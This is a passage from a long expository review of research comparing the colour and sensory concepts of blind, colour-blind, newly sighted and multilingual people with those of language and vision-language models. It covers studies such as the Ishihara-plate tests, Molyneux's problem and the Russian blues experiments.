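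Indirect connections of this kind partly answer the earlier objection that people mention white elephants more often than grey ones, because a learner can draw on everything said about elephants, not just the colour words beside their name. Hauptman and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues' finding that some smaller language models instead rely on raw word frequency and choose unusual colours that people mention often, such as green for bananas. Blind people don't seem to make this mistake, and larger models generally give the colours that sighted people would.

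Even if word patterns predict blind people's associations, that doesn't prove blind people learned those associations by tracking the patterns. Someone who knows that fire is hot and has heard that it is red can associate red with heat without tracking how often the words occur together.

Sight seems to strengthen at least one association, between red and heaviness, though the evidence here is a single question about one pair of colours. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, asked 46 sighted people and 46 people who had lost their sight before the age of three whether red or yellow is heavier. Most people in both groups chose red, but the paper's test statistics imply that about 42 sighted participants did, compared with about 31 blind ones. The researchers also asked whether a boulder is sweet or sour. Blind participants were at least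 as likely as sighted ones to choose "sour", so a general reluctance to make odd comparisons doesn't explain their weaker preference for red.

Early studies of language models examined whether the relations between colour words inside a model resemble the relations between the colours people see. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three text-only models that are now very old. They placed 18 common colour words in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. The positions came from a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour samples. They then put each colour word into the same set of sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and recorded the models' representations.

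The two structures matched to some extent. In both BERT and CIELAB, for example, violet was close to purple and lavender and far from olive and black. BERT's best correlation with CIELAB in these sentences was only 0.24, although this was measured with Kendall's tau, which tends to give lower numbers than other correlations. A simpler method that gives each word a single fixed list of numbers scored 0.23, so BERT's more elaborate processing added almost nothing on this measure. From text alone, these models had learned roughly which colours are alike, but not much detail.

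### Colours that look alike and colours that mean the same

Later models did far better, as a comparison with colour-blind people shows. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) used ratings of how different the two colours in a pair looked, with pairs drawn from 93 colours. The ratings came from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs from hex codes, which are six-character codes for the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour (pure red is FF0000).

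GPT-4's ratings correlated with those of people with typical vision at 0.77, GPT-3.5's at 0.62, and distances in CIELAB, which require no language model, at 0.71. To see whether these correlations reflected a detailed match, the researchers removed the colour labels and used an algorithm to find the pairing between two similarity matrices that best preserved the distances between colours. They then counted how often the algorithm paired a colour with itself.

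| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation | Colours correctly paired |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| CIELAB distances | 0.71 | 4.3% |

Random pairing would get about 1% right. The CIELAB figures show that a correlation can be fairly high even when almost no individual colours are matched correctly. They also suggest that GPT-4 did more than apply a standard colour formula to the codes. The match doesn't prove that text was enough, since GPT-4 may have trained on images. But GPT-4V did slightly worse when shown the colours themselves, so the match didn't depend on seeing them during the test.

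The colour-blind group's ratings correlated relatively weakly with everyone else's, which makes sense because the rating task depends directly on what participants can see. GPT-4 therefore seems closer than colour-blind people to people with typical vision in judging which colours look alike.

Colour-blind people know more about colour than they can see. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* describes earlier studies in which they arranged colours by similarity. They arranged patches of colour by only two contrasts, blue with yellow and dark with light. When they arranged colour words, they also used the contrast between red and green, which they had presumably learned from other people.

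In the main experiment in *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, 64 colour-blind men and 66 other men in Switzerland chose which of 20 emotions went with each of 12 colours, shown either as words or as patches. Both groups often connected red with love and anger, yellow with joy, and brown with disgust. The two groups' patterns of association correlated at 0.82 for words and 0.80 for patches. Men with severe colour blindness were no less likely to make the associations than men with mild colour blindness.

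The high correlation for patches could arise even if the two groups felt differently on seeing them. The patches were clear examples of each colour, and the colour-blind men named them almost as the others did, so they could have identified a patch as red and then recalled what red stands for. Their vision may still have had a small effect, because associations with words and with patches matched less closely among colour-blind men (0.74) than among the others (0.83).

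The exception was purple, for which the groups' associations barely correlated. Some colour-blind people mistake purple for blue, but this can't be the whole explanation because the groups also disagreed about the word "purple". A lifetime of seeing purple things as blue might have given the word a different meaning for colour-blind people. The difference could also be chance, since each group in the final comparison had only 24 to 31 men and the groups didn't differ significantly on any particular emotion.

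### What colour is "gricker"?

If colour-blind people and language models both learned what colours stand for only from language, they should have similar associations. Ethan Nadler, Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study, which they summarise in the Cognitive Science Society's *Color Metaphors, Language Models, and Embodied Minds*. They used GPT-3.5, which avoids the dispute over GPT-4's training.

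Stanford's *Does AI interpret colors like we do?* describes a survey of more than 500 men with typical colour vision and more than 150 colour-blind men. The researchers also put each question to GPT-3.5 more than 100 times. Participants chose which of a dozen colours best and least matched various words. The words, few of which had an obvious colour, included emotions, academic subjects, the numbers one to five and invented words such as "gricker".

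For any given word, about 20% to 40% of people chose the same colour, compared with 8% by chance. GPT-3.5 was consistent too. Like people, it most often chose blue for maths, but it overwhelmingly chose green for "gricker", while people most often chose grey. Overall, colour-blind men and men with typical vision shared more associations with each other than with GPT-3.5.

In AIhub's *Statistical or embodied?* (2026), Guilbeault argues that if colour-blind people understood colour through statistical patterns in language, their answers should have resembled GPT-3.5's more. He notes that they still see some colours or shades of grey, and that they have emotions and hear sounds like anyone else. People generally agree that the made-up word "kiki" suits a spiky shape better than a round one, and colour-blind people can draw on similar intuitions when they choose a colour for "gricker".

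This is good evidence that colour-blind people don't learn from language in the way GPT-3.5 did, but it doesn't show that seeing colour explains the difference. Both groups of men also have bodies, schooling and everyday conversation, which GPT-3.5 lacked. People born blind would have made a better test, because they have all three but no experience of colour. GPT-3.5 may also have relied on spelling, since "green" and "gricker" begin with the same two letters, though so does "grey".

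GPT-3.5 had more trouble when it had to use its colour associations in a new way. When asked for the opposite of the colour of maths, people most often chose pink and GPT-3.5 most often chose purple. The question has no correct answer, so disagreeing with people isn't necessarily a mistake. But the researchers found many of the model's opposites nonsensical, and it often failed to reverse its associations coherently.

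It also struggled with unfamiliar metaphors. A person or model can learn what "red alert" means by encountering the phrase often enough, but this won't help with a new phrase like "it was a very pink party". The University of Southern California's Chan division gives the example "the meeting made him burgundy". A reader could interpret this by recalling that burgundy is a dark red and that faces redden with anger or embarrassment, then inferring that a deeper red may mean a stronger feeling.

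Guilbeault doubts that more text alone would fix these problems, since GPT-3.5 had already trained on most of the internet. But one old model's mistakes can't establish that, because a later text-only model might combine the same facts more successfully. That would show that the information was already in the text.

The researchers also asked people, including professional painters, to explain their answers. Painters were the most likely to appeal to what colours look or feel like. This may be because working with colour gives them a richer understanding of it. But painters also spend a lot of time talking about colour, so they may just be better at describing what other people know too.

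### What images add to colour associations

The best recent evidence on whether images help comes from Mukherjee and colleagues, whose study used finer shades than basic colour words distinguish. Students at an American university each rated how strongly they associated 71 colours with five of 70 concepts, which ranged from carrots and beaches to justice and driving. GPT-4 rated all 4,970 combinations from hex codes, and GPT-4V also rated patches of colour. The researchers correlated the models' ratings with the students' average ratings for each concept.

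| Model and how it received the colours | Average correlation with people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, hex codes, one rating each | 0.71 |
| GPT-4, hex codes, average of ten ratings | 0.73 |
| GPT-4V, colour patches | 0.76 |
| GPT-4V, colour patches and hex codes | 0.80 |
| Human ceiling | 0.93 |

Patches alone were not reliably better than the best result from hex codes, but GPT-4V improved clearly when given both. All the models still fell well short of the human ceiling. Their performance depended less on whether a concept was abstract than on whether people linked it to a few particular colours. GPT-4 matched people's ratings well for love, which is abstract but has strong colour associations. It matched them poorly for birds, which are concrete but come in many colours, so people spread their ratings more evenly. People also agreed less with each other about concepts like birds.

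GPT-4 and GPT-4V may differ in more than their exposure to images, so Mukherjee and colleagues also tested a matched pair of small models from a newer family. Qwen-3 takes only text, while Qwen-3-VL also takes images. Qwen-3's average correlation with people was just under 0.4, and Qwen-3-VL's was 0.50. The researchers attribute the improvement to the combination of text and images.

However, during the test the vision-language model was shown the colour as well as its hex code, while the text-only model was given only the code. The vision-language model may therefore have scored higher because it could more easily identify the colour in question, not because it had learned more humanlike associations from images. Giving both models only the hex code would better test the effect of training on images.

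Text-only models may also get some visual information from hex codes, which specify exact colours in the code for web pages, often next to writing about things that have those colours. A model can learn from this that certain codes go with sunsets or lemons. People born blind don't hear anything like this in conversation.

A model's colour associations can be useful even when they don't fully match people's. In another experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues, 93 students matched four words to the four coloured bars of an unlabelled chart. When the researchers chose the colours using GPT-4V's ratings, the students matched 81% correctly, so they could usually work out what the colours stood for. Participants in an earlier study, which used human ratings, got 66% right. The difference doesn't show that GPT-4V understands colour better than people do, because the earlier study ran online during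 the pandemic, when participants may have paid less attention.

The results may not carry over to other populations. Fukushima, Eshita and Fukuhara (2024) compared models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o with more than 10,000 Japanese participants, using 17 colours and 80 words, in *Advancements and limitations of LLMs in replicating human color-word associations*. The models distinguished the colours from each other much as people did, but differed systematically from people in which words they linked to each colour. Colour-blind people show the reverse pattern, confusing some of the colours but largely agreeing with others about what colours mean.

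### Predicting what a colour-blind person sees

A model that describes images to people may need to know how an image looks to someone with different colour vision. *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods* (Hayashi, Ozaki and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six vision-language models know this, using the Ishihara plates that opticians use, in which coloured dots form a number. On one plate, people with typical colour vision see an 8, while many with red-green colour blindness see a 3. The researchers told each model to answer as a person with a particular kind of colour vision and asked what number it saw.

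All six models could describe colour blindness and the purpose of the plates. When asked to answer as someone with typical vision, GPT-4o got 90.5% of the plates right, and the other models got between zero and 71.4%. When asked to answer as someone with either kind of red-green colour blindness, no model got more than 24% right. Most still gave the number that a person with typical vision would see. For protanopia, in which the eye lacks the cells most sensitive to red light, two models got only one of 17 plates right. Everyone sees a 12 on that plate.

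Explaining the condition in the prompt, or giving an example of what a colour-blind person sees on another plate, made little consistent difference. The researchers also trained an older Qwen model on 10,000 artificial plates. It became much better at reading the plates as people with typical vision do, but no better at predicting what colour-blind people see. It had learned to find numbers among dots, which doesn't require knowing how the dots look to someone else.

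These models therefore had facts about colour blindness that they couldn't apply to a particular image. They resemble the blind people who knew that bananas are yellow but didn't use colour when comparing fruit, except that the models needed the fact for their task. The answer key is simplified, because it assumes that one type of colour-sensitive cell is completely missing. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* notes that this is true of fewer than a third of colour-blind men of European origin. People with typical vision would probably find the task hard too, since knowing that someone confuses red with green doesn't make the 3 any easier to see.

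## People who gain sight late

People born blind know a great deal about things they have never seen. If they gained sight, they might recognise those things immediately, or they might have to learn which sights go with what they already know. William Molyneux, an Irish scientist and politician, raised this problem in a letter to Locke in 1688. He imagined a man born blind who can tell a cube from a sphere by touch and then gains his sight. Could the man tell which was which by sight alone?

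Molyneux's question is about whether concepts that someone formed without a sense connect to that sense once they gain it. This matters for AI because developers often add vision to a language model already trained on text.

Molyneux and Locke both thought the man would fail at first, because he would know how the corner of a cube feels but not how it looks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molyneux's Problem*, many scholars find this answer hard to reconcile with Locke's view that people learn about shape through both sight and touch. One suggestion is that Locke thought the two senses share only ideas of flat shapes, so the man would have to learn to see solid ones.

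Gottfried Leibniz thought the man could tell the cube from the sphere by sight if he had time to reason. A cube has eight corners that stand out from the rest of its surface, while a sphere is the same all over, and this is true whether someone sees the objects or feels them. *Investigating what felt shapes look like* compares recognizing shapes this way to noticing that something seen and something felt happen at the same moment, which people don't seem to have to learn.

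The philosopher Gareth Evans later asked whether people use a single concept of a square for both sight and touch, or learn to connect two separate concepts. *Newly Sighted Perceivers and the Relation Between Sight and Touch* explains why success on Molyneux's test wouldn't settle this. Even if the man had two concepts, seeing a square might bring the feel of one to mind through a hardwired association. Evans thought failure would be more telling, if the man could see the shapes properly and had time to think.

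### Matching what they saw to what they felt

Surgeons have reported on newly sighted patients since 1728, when William Cheselden described a boy who thought everything he saw was touching his eyes. Suitable patients are now rare in rich countries, where doctors usually treat cataracts in infancy. In 2011, Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues published a study of five patients, aged 8 to 17, from Project Prakash, which treats blind children in India. Four had been born with cataracts and one with clouded corneas. Before surgery they could tell light from dark but couldn't make out shapes.

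Within two days of the first operation, the patients tried to match objects that looked like large toy building blocks. They felt or looked at one block, then tried to pick it out from a pair. There were 20 pairs, and guessing would give a score of 50%.

| First block | Choice between two blocks | Average correct |
|---|---|---|
| By touch | By touch | 98% |
| By sight | By sight | 92% |
| By touch | By sight | 58% |

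The high scores show that the patients understood the task and could tell the blocks apart using either sense alone. But when they felt a block and then had to find it by sight, they did little or no better than guessing.

Three of the patients later tried again with new blocks, without training in between. Cheng (2015), in *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically*, puts their average score at about 80%. Only one patient took the second test after five days, the time people often give for this improvement. Another took it after a week and the third after nearly five months, so the evidence for very fast learning comes from two children.

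### Could the patients see the shapes?

The philosopher John Schwenkler objected that the patients may not have seen the blocks well enough for a fair test. As Connolly (2013) explains, they saw each block from only one angle, so they could match one seen block to another using shadows or a rough outline. These clues wouldn't help them recognise by sight a solid shape they had felt. In another study, patients who had gained sight two weeks to three months earlier still couldn't see the sides of a cube or pyramid as parts of one object.

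Held and colleagues partly answered this. Learning to see solid objects seems to take months, so it can't easily explain an improvement within days. They thought the patients had instead learned to match simpler features that people can both see and feel, such as corners and curved edges. If the patients could already see these features two days after surgery, they lacked the link between sight and touch. But this argument doesn't apply to the patient who was retested after nearly five months, because that patient's vision had time to improve.

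Schwenkler suggested letting the patients or the objects move, which would reveal more of each shape. Connolly replied that newly sighted people may not be able to use movement to judge depth either, and preferred a test with circles and squares drawn in raised lines. Cheng pointed out that blind people find raised-line drawings hard to identify by touch. Blind children often make mistakes even with simple ones, and many aren't sure whether a shape needs an unbroken outline. So a child might fail to match a felt square with a seen one because their concept of a square differs from a sighted person's.

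A later test used both solid shapes and pictures. *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* (Maimon, Netzer and colleagues, 2023) describes children in Ethiopia, including two boys aged 11 and 13 born with cataracts in both eyes. Four or five days after surgery, the boys felt a wooden shape inside a bag and picked out the matching shape by sight. Each got nine out of ten trials right, which someone guessing would do only about 1% of the time. Neither boy could combine the images from his two eyes to see depth, so the task doesn't require that ability. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2016) describe another newly sighted child who quickly learned to combine touch and sight.

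The boys' success doesn't contradict the earlier failures, because the boys had already had several days to learn. They could also see hand movements before surgery, which Held's patients could not. The result is also less secure than it looks, because a third boy, who had been blind in only one eye, got just six out of ten. He had had his whole life to learn what felt shapes look like, so his low score suggests that ten trials were too few or that the task was hard for some other reason.

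Even a perfect test of these patients might not reveal how sight and touch work together in other people. *Newly Sighted Perceivers and the Relation Between Sight and Touch* describes an experiment in which sighted people studied objects by sight or touch and then tried to recognise them. Turning an object made it harder to recognise with the same sense, but made no difference when people switched senses. This suggests that sighted people link the senses through a representation that doesn't depend on the object's orientation. The brain probably forms this representation late in visual processing, and years of blindness seem to impair the later stages most. Patients may therefore fail the test because they lack the visual representation that other people use to link sight and touch.

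### What patients learn to see

Treated patients gain some visual abilities quickly and others slowly or never. The same paper describes a study in which 11 patients looked for the odd one out in a display. They could find an item that differed in colour, size or flat shape, but not one that differed in solid shape. When patients in another study counted the objects in a picture, they treated the bright and shaded sides of a ball as separate objects.

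One man, known as M.M., lost his sight at three and regained it forty years later. He could name simple flat shapes and tell faces from other things, but he recognised only a quarter of common objects and couldn't reliably read facial expressions. More than a decade later, his vision had not significantly improved. M.M. presumably knew what smiles were, so he could have shared other people's understanding of them without being able to recognise them reliably by sight.

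Some people find their new sight so hard to interpret that they go back to living as blind people, according to *‘Visual’ parsing can be taught quickly without visual experience during critical periods*. In the same study, adults born blind received structured training with a device that turns images into sound, after which they could pick out overlapping shapes and perceive solid objects as single things. Some of the difficulties of newly sighted patients may therefore come from a lack of suitable training, not only from missing a critical period in childhood.

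Patients can also learn to combine sight with touch. *Development of multisensory integration following prolonged early-onset visual deprivation* (Senna, Andres and colleagues, 2021) found that this ability develops quickly after surgery and that some patients combine the two senses optimally within years. The optimal method weights each sense in proportion to one divided by the variance of its errors, so the more reliable sense counts more. If someone's judgements of a block's width have a standard deviation of 2 mm by sight and 4 mm by touch, sight should count four times as much as touch. If the errors are independent, the combined judgement has a standard deviation of about 1.8 mm, which is more precise than either sense alone.

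Experience that pairs the senses seems to help people who gain sight late develop a sense of space. In *Multisensory training improves the development of spatial cognition after sight restoration*, Senna, Piller and colleagues (2024) gave patients brief training in which sights and sounds accompanied the patients' movements, and their spatial sense quickly improved. But links between the senses that people learn late may work differently from those they learn as babies. *A Sensitive Period for Automaticity Rather than Ability* concludes that people need vision early in life to register automatically where a touch falls in the space they see, although those who gain sight later can still work it out.

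### Does sight change what patients already think?

Some evidence suggests that gaining sight changes people's expectations about which sensory properties go together. In *Visual experience shapes the Bouba-Kiki effect and the size-weight illusion*, Piller, Senna and Ernst (2023) tested two effects common in sighted people. One is the tendency to match "kiki" with a spiky shape and "bouba" with a round one. The other is an illusion in which the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier. This illusion depends on expecting the objects to differ in weight.

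| Group | Matched "kiki" with the spiky shape | Experienced the weight illusion |
|---|---|---|
| Patients less than six months after surgery | 58% | 60% |
| Patients more than six months after surgery | 91% | 91% |
| Sighted people | 93% | 93% |

The recently treated patients could have been guessing, while those with more visual experience responded much like sighted people. Sharper eyesight probably doesn't explain the difference, because 27 patients whose eyesight was tested in both periods showed no significant improvement. However, the groups were small, and the study compared patients at different stages rather than following the same people over time.

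The earlier *A Protracted Sensitive Period Regulates the Development of Cross-Modal Sound–Shape Associations* (Sourav, Kekunnaya and colleagues, 2019) did not find the "kiki" effect in treated patients and argued that it depends on seeing early in life. Piller and colleagues, who did find it, suggest that their own shapes, solid black with longer spikes, were easier for people with poor vision to see.

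Neither effect shows whether sight changes a concept such as "swan". A more direct test would be to have patients sort animals before surgery and again a year later. If they began grouping swans with polar bears by colour, they might only have learned some new facts. If they also began to judge the two animals as more alike in general, their concepts would have changed more deeply.

### First sight in chicks

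Because long blindness impairs vision, some researchers have tested newborns instead. The results for human babies are mixed. In a 1979 experiment, month-old babies looked longer at a pacifier like the one they had just sucked, but Daphne Maurer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1999 and didn't find the effect. In another study, newborns looked longer at the shape they had *not* felt, and researchers counted this as a sign of recognition too.

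Chicks allow a cleaner test because they hatch with well-developed senses and a short time in the dark doesn't harm their sight. In *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem* (2024), Versace, Freeland and Emmerson hatched chicks in darkness and left them for at least a day with either smooth wooden cubes or cubes with protruding bolts. The chicks then saw both kinds in the light but couldn't touch them. Chicks tend to approach familiar objects, and those that had felt smooth cubes spent 61% of their choice time near the smooth one, compared with 45% for those that had felt bumpy cubes. The difference appeared within the first minute.

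This is good evidence that an animal can link touch to sight without having used them together. But the test was easier than Molyneux's, since every object was a cube and the chicks may have recognised bumpiness rather than overall shape. The analysis also left out 31 of the 103 chicks because they approached neither object. The chicks that had felt bumpy cubes showed no clear preference, so most of the effect came from the others. Humans may also be born with such a link, and long blindness may then weaken it.

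### Attaching vision to a language model

People who gain sight after years of blindness do not seem to link what they see automatically to the concepts they already have. They probably learn the link by seeing and touching the same things, but Held's patients also got more practice at seeing between tests, so the study couldn't separate the two explanations.

Many vision-language models have to learn a similar link, because developers often build them by attaching an image encoder to an already trained language model. At first, the language model can't use the encoder's output, even if the encoder distinguishes cubes from spheres. Developers train a connecting network on images paired with text. This network learns to convert the encoder's output for a picture of a cube into numbers that lead the language model to write "cube". Before this training, the system is a little like Held's patients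 two days after surgery, who could tell the blocks apart by sight and by touch but couldn't match a block they had felt to one they saw.

However, the encoder has usually trained on a huge number of images, whereas the patients' visual systems had developed with almost none. In this respect, the model is more like the man Molyneux imagined than the patients are, because he sees well but doesn't yet know what he is seeing. Some encoders, such as CLIP's, have already learned to connect images with captions before anyone attaches them to another model.

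Another difference is that the patients link sight with touch, while the models link images with words. A child can both see and feel a cube's corners, and can watch a block as they turn it in their hands. A text-only model knows about cubes through words, and the word "cube" doesn't share the object's shape. The model must learn which images go with which words, usually from far more examples than a child could encounter in five days.

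Learning this link also doesn't have to change the model's existing concepts. If developers train only the connecting network, the language model processes questions without images exactly as before. The model might learn to name a flamingo in a photograph without changing how it compares flamingos with other birds in a text conversation. If developers also train the language model, its concepts can change, but some of that change could come from the text that accompanies the images.

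## Same senses, different languages and cultures

Speakers of different languages have the same senses, so comparing them tests whether the same senses are enough to give people the same concepts. Colour, space and smell are good test cases because languages describe them in very different ways.

### How languages divide up colour

Some languages have only two colour words that their speakers use consistently, while others have a dozen. In 1969, Brent Berlin and Paul Kay argued that languages add colour words in a partly fixed order, which suggested that human vision supplies the categories. *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing and the culture-fairness of visuo-spatial intelligence tests* lists three distinctions that seem close to universal: black from white, warm colours from cool ones, and red from the rest. Beyond these, languages differ a great deal, and some have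 a single word for green and blue.

*Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018) explains the variety in colour vocabularies as a trade-off between simplicity and precision. A few broad words are simple to use but give a listener little information. Adding narrower words makes the vocabulary more precise but harder for the speaker to use. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) describes how to measure both in bits. A vocabulary's complexity is how much information its words carry about the speaker's mental impression, and its informativeness is how much they carry about the actual colour.

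For example, suppose red, yellow, green and blue are equally common and form a circle in that order. Impressions are imprecise, so when a speaker has an impression of red, the object is red half the time, yellow a quarter of the time and blue a quarter of the time. The other impressions work the same way. A language with two words could use one for red and yellow and the other for green and blue. Or it could group opposites, with one word for red and green and the other for yellow and blue.

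Both vocabularies have a complexity of one bit, because the speaker chooses between two equally common words. In the first, a listener who hears the word for red and yellow learns that red and yellow each have a 3/8 chance, and green and blue each have a 1/8 chance, which gives about 0.19 bits of information. In the second, either word leaves all four colours equally likely, so it gives no information. A vocabulary is efficient if no other vocabulary of the same complexity is more informative.

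The main data came from speakers of 110 languages in non-industrialised societies, who named 330 colour chips. Their colour vocabularies are close to the theoretical limit of efficiency, and Xie and Alanwar report similar results for the names of animals and containers. The theory helps explain why languages group similar colours together, but it doesn't imply that they should all have the same categories, because small and large vocabularies can both be efficient.

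These groupings don't have to be innate either. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier, 2023) simulated generations of neural networks that learned colour words from their predecessors and used them to communicate. The networks developed efficient vocabularies similar to human ones. Neither learning nor communication alone produced this result as clearly.

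Universalists reply that people agree much more about the best example of a colour than about where the colour ends. According to Akbarinia (2025), the best examples overlap a great deal across cultures, and most scientists favour a moderate form of universalism. *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable* (2026) likewise describes the typical examples as widely shared and the boundaries as flexible. Even speakers of the same language can have different colour categories. *Basic Color Terms (BCTs) and Categories (BCCs) in Three Dialects* found that Uruguayan Spanish has a basic word for sky blue, *celeste*, but Castilian and Mexican Spanish do not.

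### The two Russian blues

Russian speakers must choose between *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones, because Russian has no general word for blue. Earlier research on other languages had found that people judge two colours to be more alike if their language gives both the same name. The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that people asked which two of three similar colour chips go together may use the colours' names because they have no better way to choose.

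*Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues, 2007) therefore used a question with a correct answer. Russian and English speakers in the Boston area saw a blue square above two others, one of which matched it exactly, and had to pick the match as quickly as they could. The analysis covered 21 people in each group.

When the blues were very similar, Russian speakers were faster if the wrong square belonged to the other Russian category. The table gives their average response times in milliseconds.

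| Second task | Wrong square in the other category | Wrong square in the same category |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,164 | 1,288 |
| Remembering a spatial pattern | 1,162 | 1,270 |
| Silently repeating digits | 1,325 | 1,260 |

English speakers showed no such advantage. Russian speakers lost theirs when they had to repeat digits, which presumably made it harder to name the colours silently. Language therefore seemed to help them during the task rather than permanently change how they saw blue.

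However, Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020) argued in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination* that the original result may have come from the choice of colours. Dark blues are harder to tell apart on a light background, and the experiment had only four trials for each pair. Russian speakers, who were slower overall, may have been especially slow with dark pairs rather than especially fast at the boundary between the two colour categories.

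When Martinovic and colleagues repeated the task with more trials per pair, they found no speed advantage at the boundary between the two blues, but they did find one between *goluboy* and green. Their screen could show only 15 of the original 20 blues, so the repeat wasn't exact. All the Russian speakers in their first experiment had also learned a second language by age seven, most often Estonian.

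The evidence from brain recordings that language affects vision has also weakened. Greek has two basic words for blue as well, and an earlier study reported that Greek speakers' brains responded unusually strongly to a change between light and dark blue, even before they paid attention to it. *Cognition does not automatically influence perception* (Martinovic, Delov and colleagues, 2026) found that these early responses depend on contrast rather than colour categories. *Perceiving colour through a language lens* (2025), a review of 72 experimental papers, notes that the effects of language vary with the task and are hard to compare because the experiments differ so much.

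Effects of language are easier to find when people have to remember a colour. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* describes experiments in which people briefly saw a colour and then picked it out from a pair. English speakers did better when the two colours fell on opposite sides of the English boundary between green and blue. Speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, did better across Berinmo boundaries but not across English ones.

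So there is little reliable evidence that language changes what people see at first glance. But people's concepts can differ even if their vision doesn't. If, as Pinker suggested, people sort colours by name when nothing else distinguishes the colours, their language affects their concepts of colour.

### When Tsimane' speakers learn Spanish

The Tsimane' are farmers and foragers in the Bolivian Amazon. Those who speak only Tsimane' use two words, *shandyes* and *yushñus*, interchangeably for greens and blues. In *Concepts Are Restructured During Language Contact*, Malik-Moraleda, Mahowald and colleagues (2023) studied what happens to these words when Tsimane' speakers learn Spanish. They asked 71 people who spoke only Tsimane', 30 who spoke only Spanish and 30 who spoke both to name 84 colour chips. The bilingual participants named the chips once in each language.

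The researchers then calculated how hard it would be for a listener to work out which chip a speaker meant. For each chip *c*, they summed *P*(*w*|*c*) × log₂(1/*P*(*c*|*w*)) over every word *w* that people used for it. The first factor is the chance that a speaker uses the word for that chip. The second is larger when a listener who hears the word would think that chip less likely. With an average of three bits, the listener is about as uncertain as someone choosing between 2³, or eight, equally likely chips.

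| Speakers and language | Average uncertainty in bits | Equivalent number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tsimane' only | 5.16 | 36 |
| Bilingual, answering in Tsimane' | 4.42 | 21 |
| Bilingual, answering in Spanish | 4.02 | 16 |
| Spanish only | 3.70 | 13 |

Even in Tsimane', bilingual speakers named colors more precisely than other Tsimane' speakers. They did this without borrowing Spanish words, and most of them used *shandyes* for green and *yushñus* for blue. They also hadn't copied the Spanish system completely. Bolivian Spanish separates light blue from dark blue, but they didn't make that distinction in Tsimane'.

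Learning Spanish may not have caused the difference. All the bilingual participants lived in San Borja, a town more industrialised than the villages they came from, and people there may talk about colour more. The study also compared different people instead of following the same people as they learned Spanish. Saima Malik-Moraleda told PsyPost that it tested how people talk about colours, not how they perceive them. Still, the researchers had screened everyone for colour blindness, and the groups categorised the same chips differently despite having no known difference in colour vision.

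The results also weaken one of the original arguments for universal colour categories. Berlin and Kay's participants were all bilingual and mostly lived in the United States, so their categories may have been similar partly because they had learned English. A later survey by Kay and others tested people who spoke only one language and found more variety.

### Left, right and north

An English speaker might say that a cup is to the left of a plate. A speaker of Guugu Yimithirr, an Aboriginal language of Australia, would use a compass direction instead, such as north. The linguist Stephen Levinson called this an absolute frame of reference. He distinguished it from a relative frame, which depends on a viewer's position, and an intrinsic frame, which depends on an object's own front and back, as in "the ball in front of the car".

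To see whether these habits affect thought, Levinson and his colleagues showed people a row of toy animals on a table. The participants then turned around and recreated the row on another table. Suppose someone facing north sees a pig on the left and a cow on the right. After turning to face south, they can put the pig on their left again, which moves it from the west end of the row to the east end, or they can keep it at the west end, which is now on their right. Dutch speakers mostly preserved left and right. Speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language that uses "uphill" and "downhill" where English uses "left" and "right", mostly preserved the direction in the landscape.

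Peggy Li and Lila Gleitman objected in 2002 that a layout preserving left and right and one preserving compass direction could both count as "the same", so participants had to guess which one the researchers wanted. They suggested that surroundings might also affect the guess. In their experiments, American students often stopped preserving left and right when a prominent landmark was nearby. Levinson's group replied that the students were following the landmark, not a fixed direction. Li and other colleagues later gave Tzeltal speakers tasks with only one correct answer and found that they could reason well about their own left and right.

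Tzeltal speakers therefore don't lack the concept of left and right. They and Dutch speakers more plausibly differ in which frame of reference they use by default, though landscape and schooling may contribute to this difference as well as language. So the two groups still differ in which arrangements they treat as the same.

The meaning of a relative frame can also differ between the languages that use one. A ball has no front of its own, so speakers have to assign it one. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes three conventions.

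| Language | "In front of the ball" | "To the left of the ball" |
|---|---|---|
| English | Between the speaker and the ball | On the speaker's left |
| Tamil | Between the speaker and the ball | On the speaker's right |
| Hausa | On the far side of the ball | On the speaker's left |

English speakers treat the ball as if it were a reflection facing them. Tamil speakers treat it more like a person who has turned to face them, and Hausa speakers treat it as if it faced the same way as they do. These are preferences, and Hausa speakers can also use the English convention for front and back, though they like it less. Speakers of the three languages could see the ball in the same place and disagree about whether it was behind something.

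### Naming smells

English speakers find smells hard to name. They usually mention a source, such as lemon, because English has few words that describe a smell itself, the way "red" describes a colour. Jahai, a language of hunter-gatherers in the Malay Peninsula, has about a dozen such words. One applies to the smells of petrol, smoke and bat droppings.

In 2014, Asifa Majid and Niclas Burenhult asked Jahai and English speakers to name 12 smells, such as cinnamon and lemon, and 80 colour chips. They measured agreement as the chance that two answers would match, as Kim and colleagues did with labels for piles of animals. Jahai speakers agreed about as much on smells as on colours. English speakers agreed much more on colours than on smells, and gave long, hesitant descriptions of the smells.

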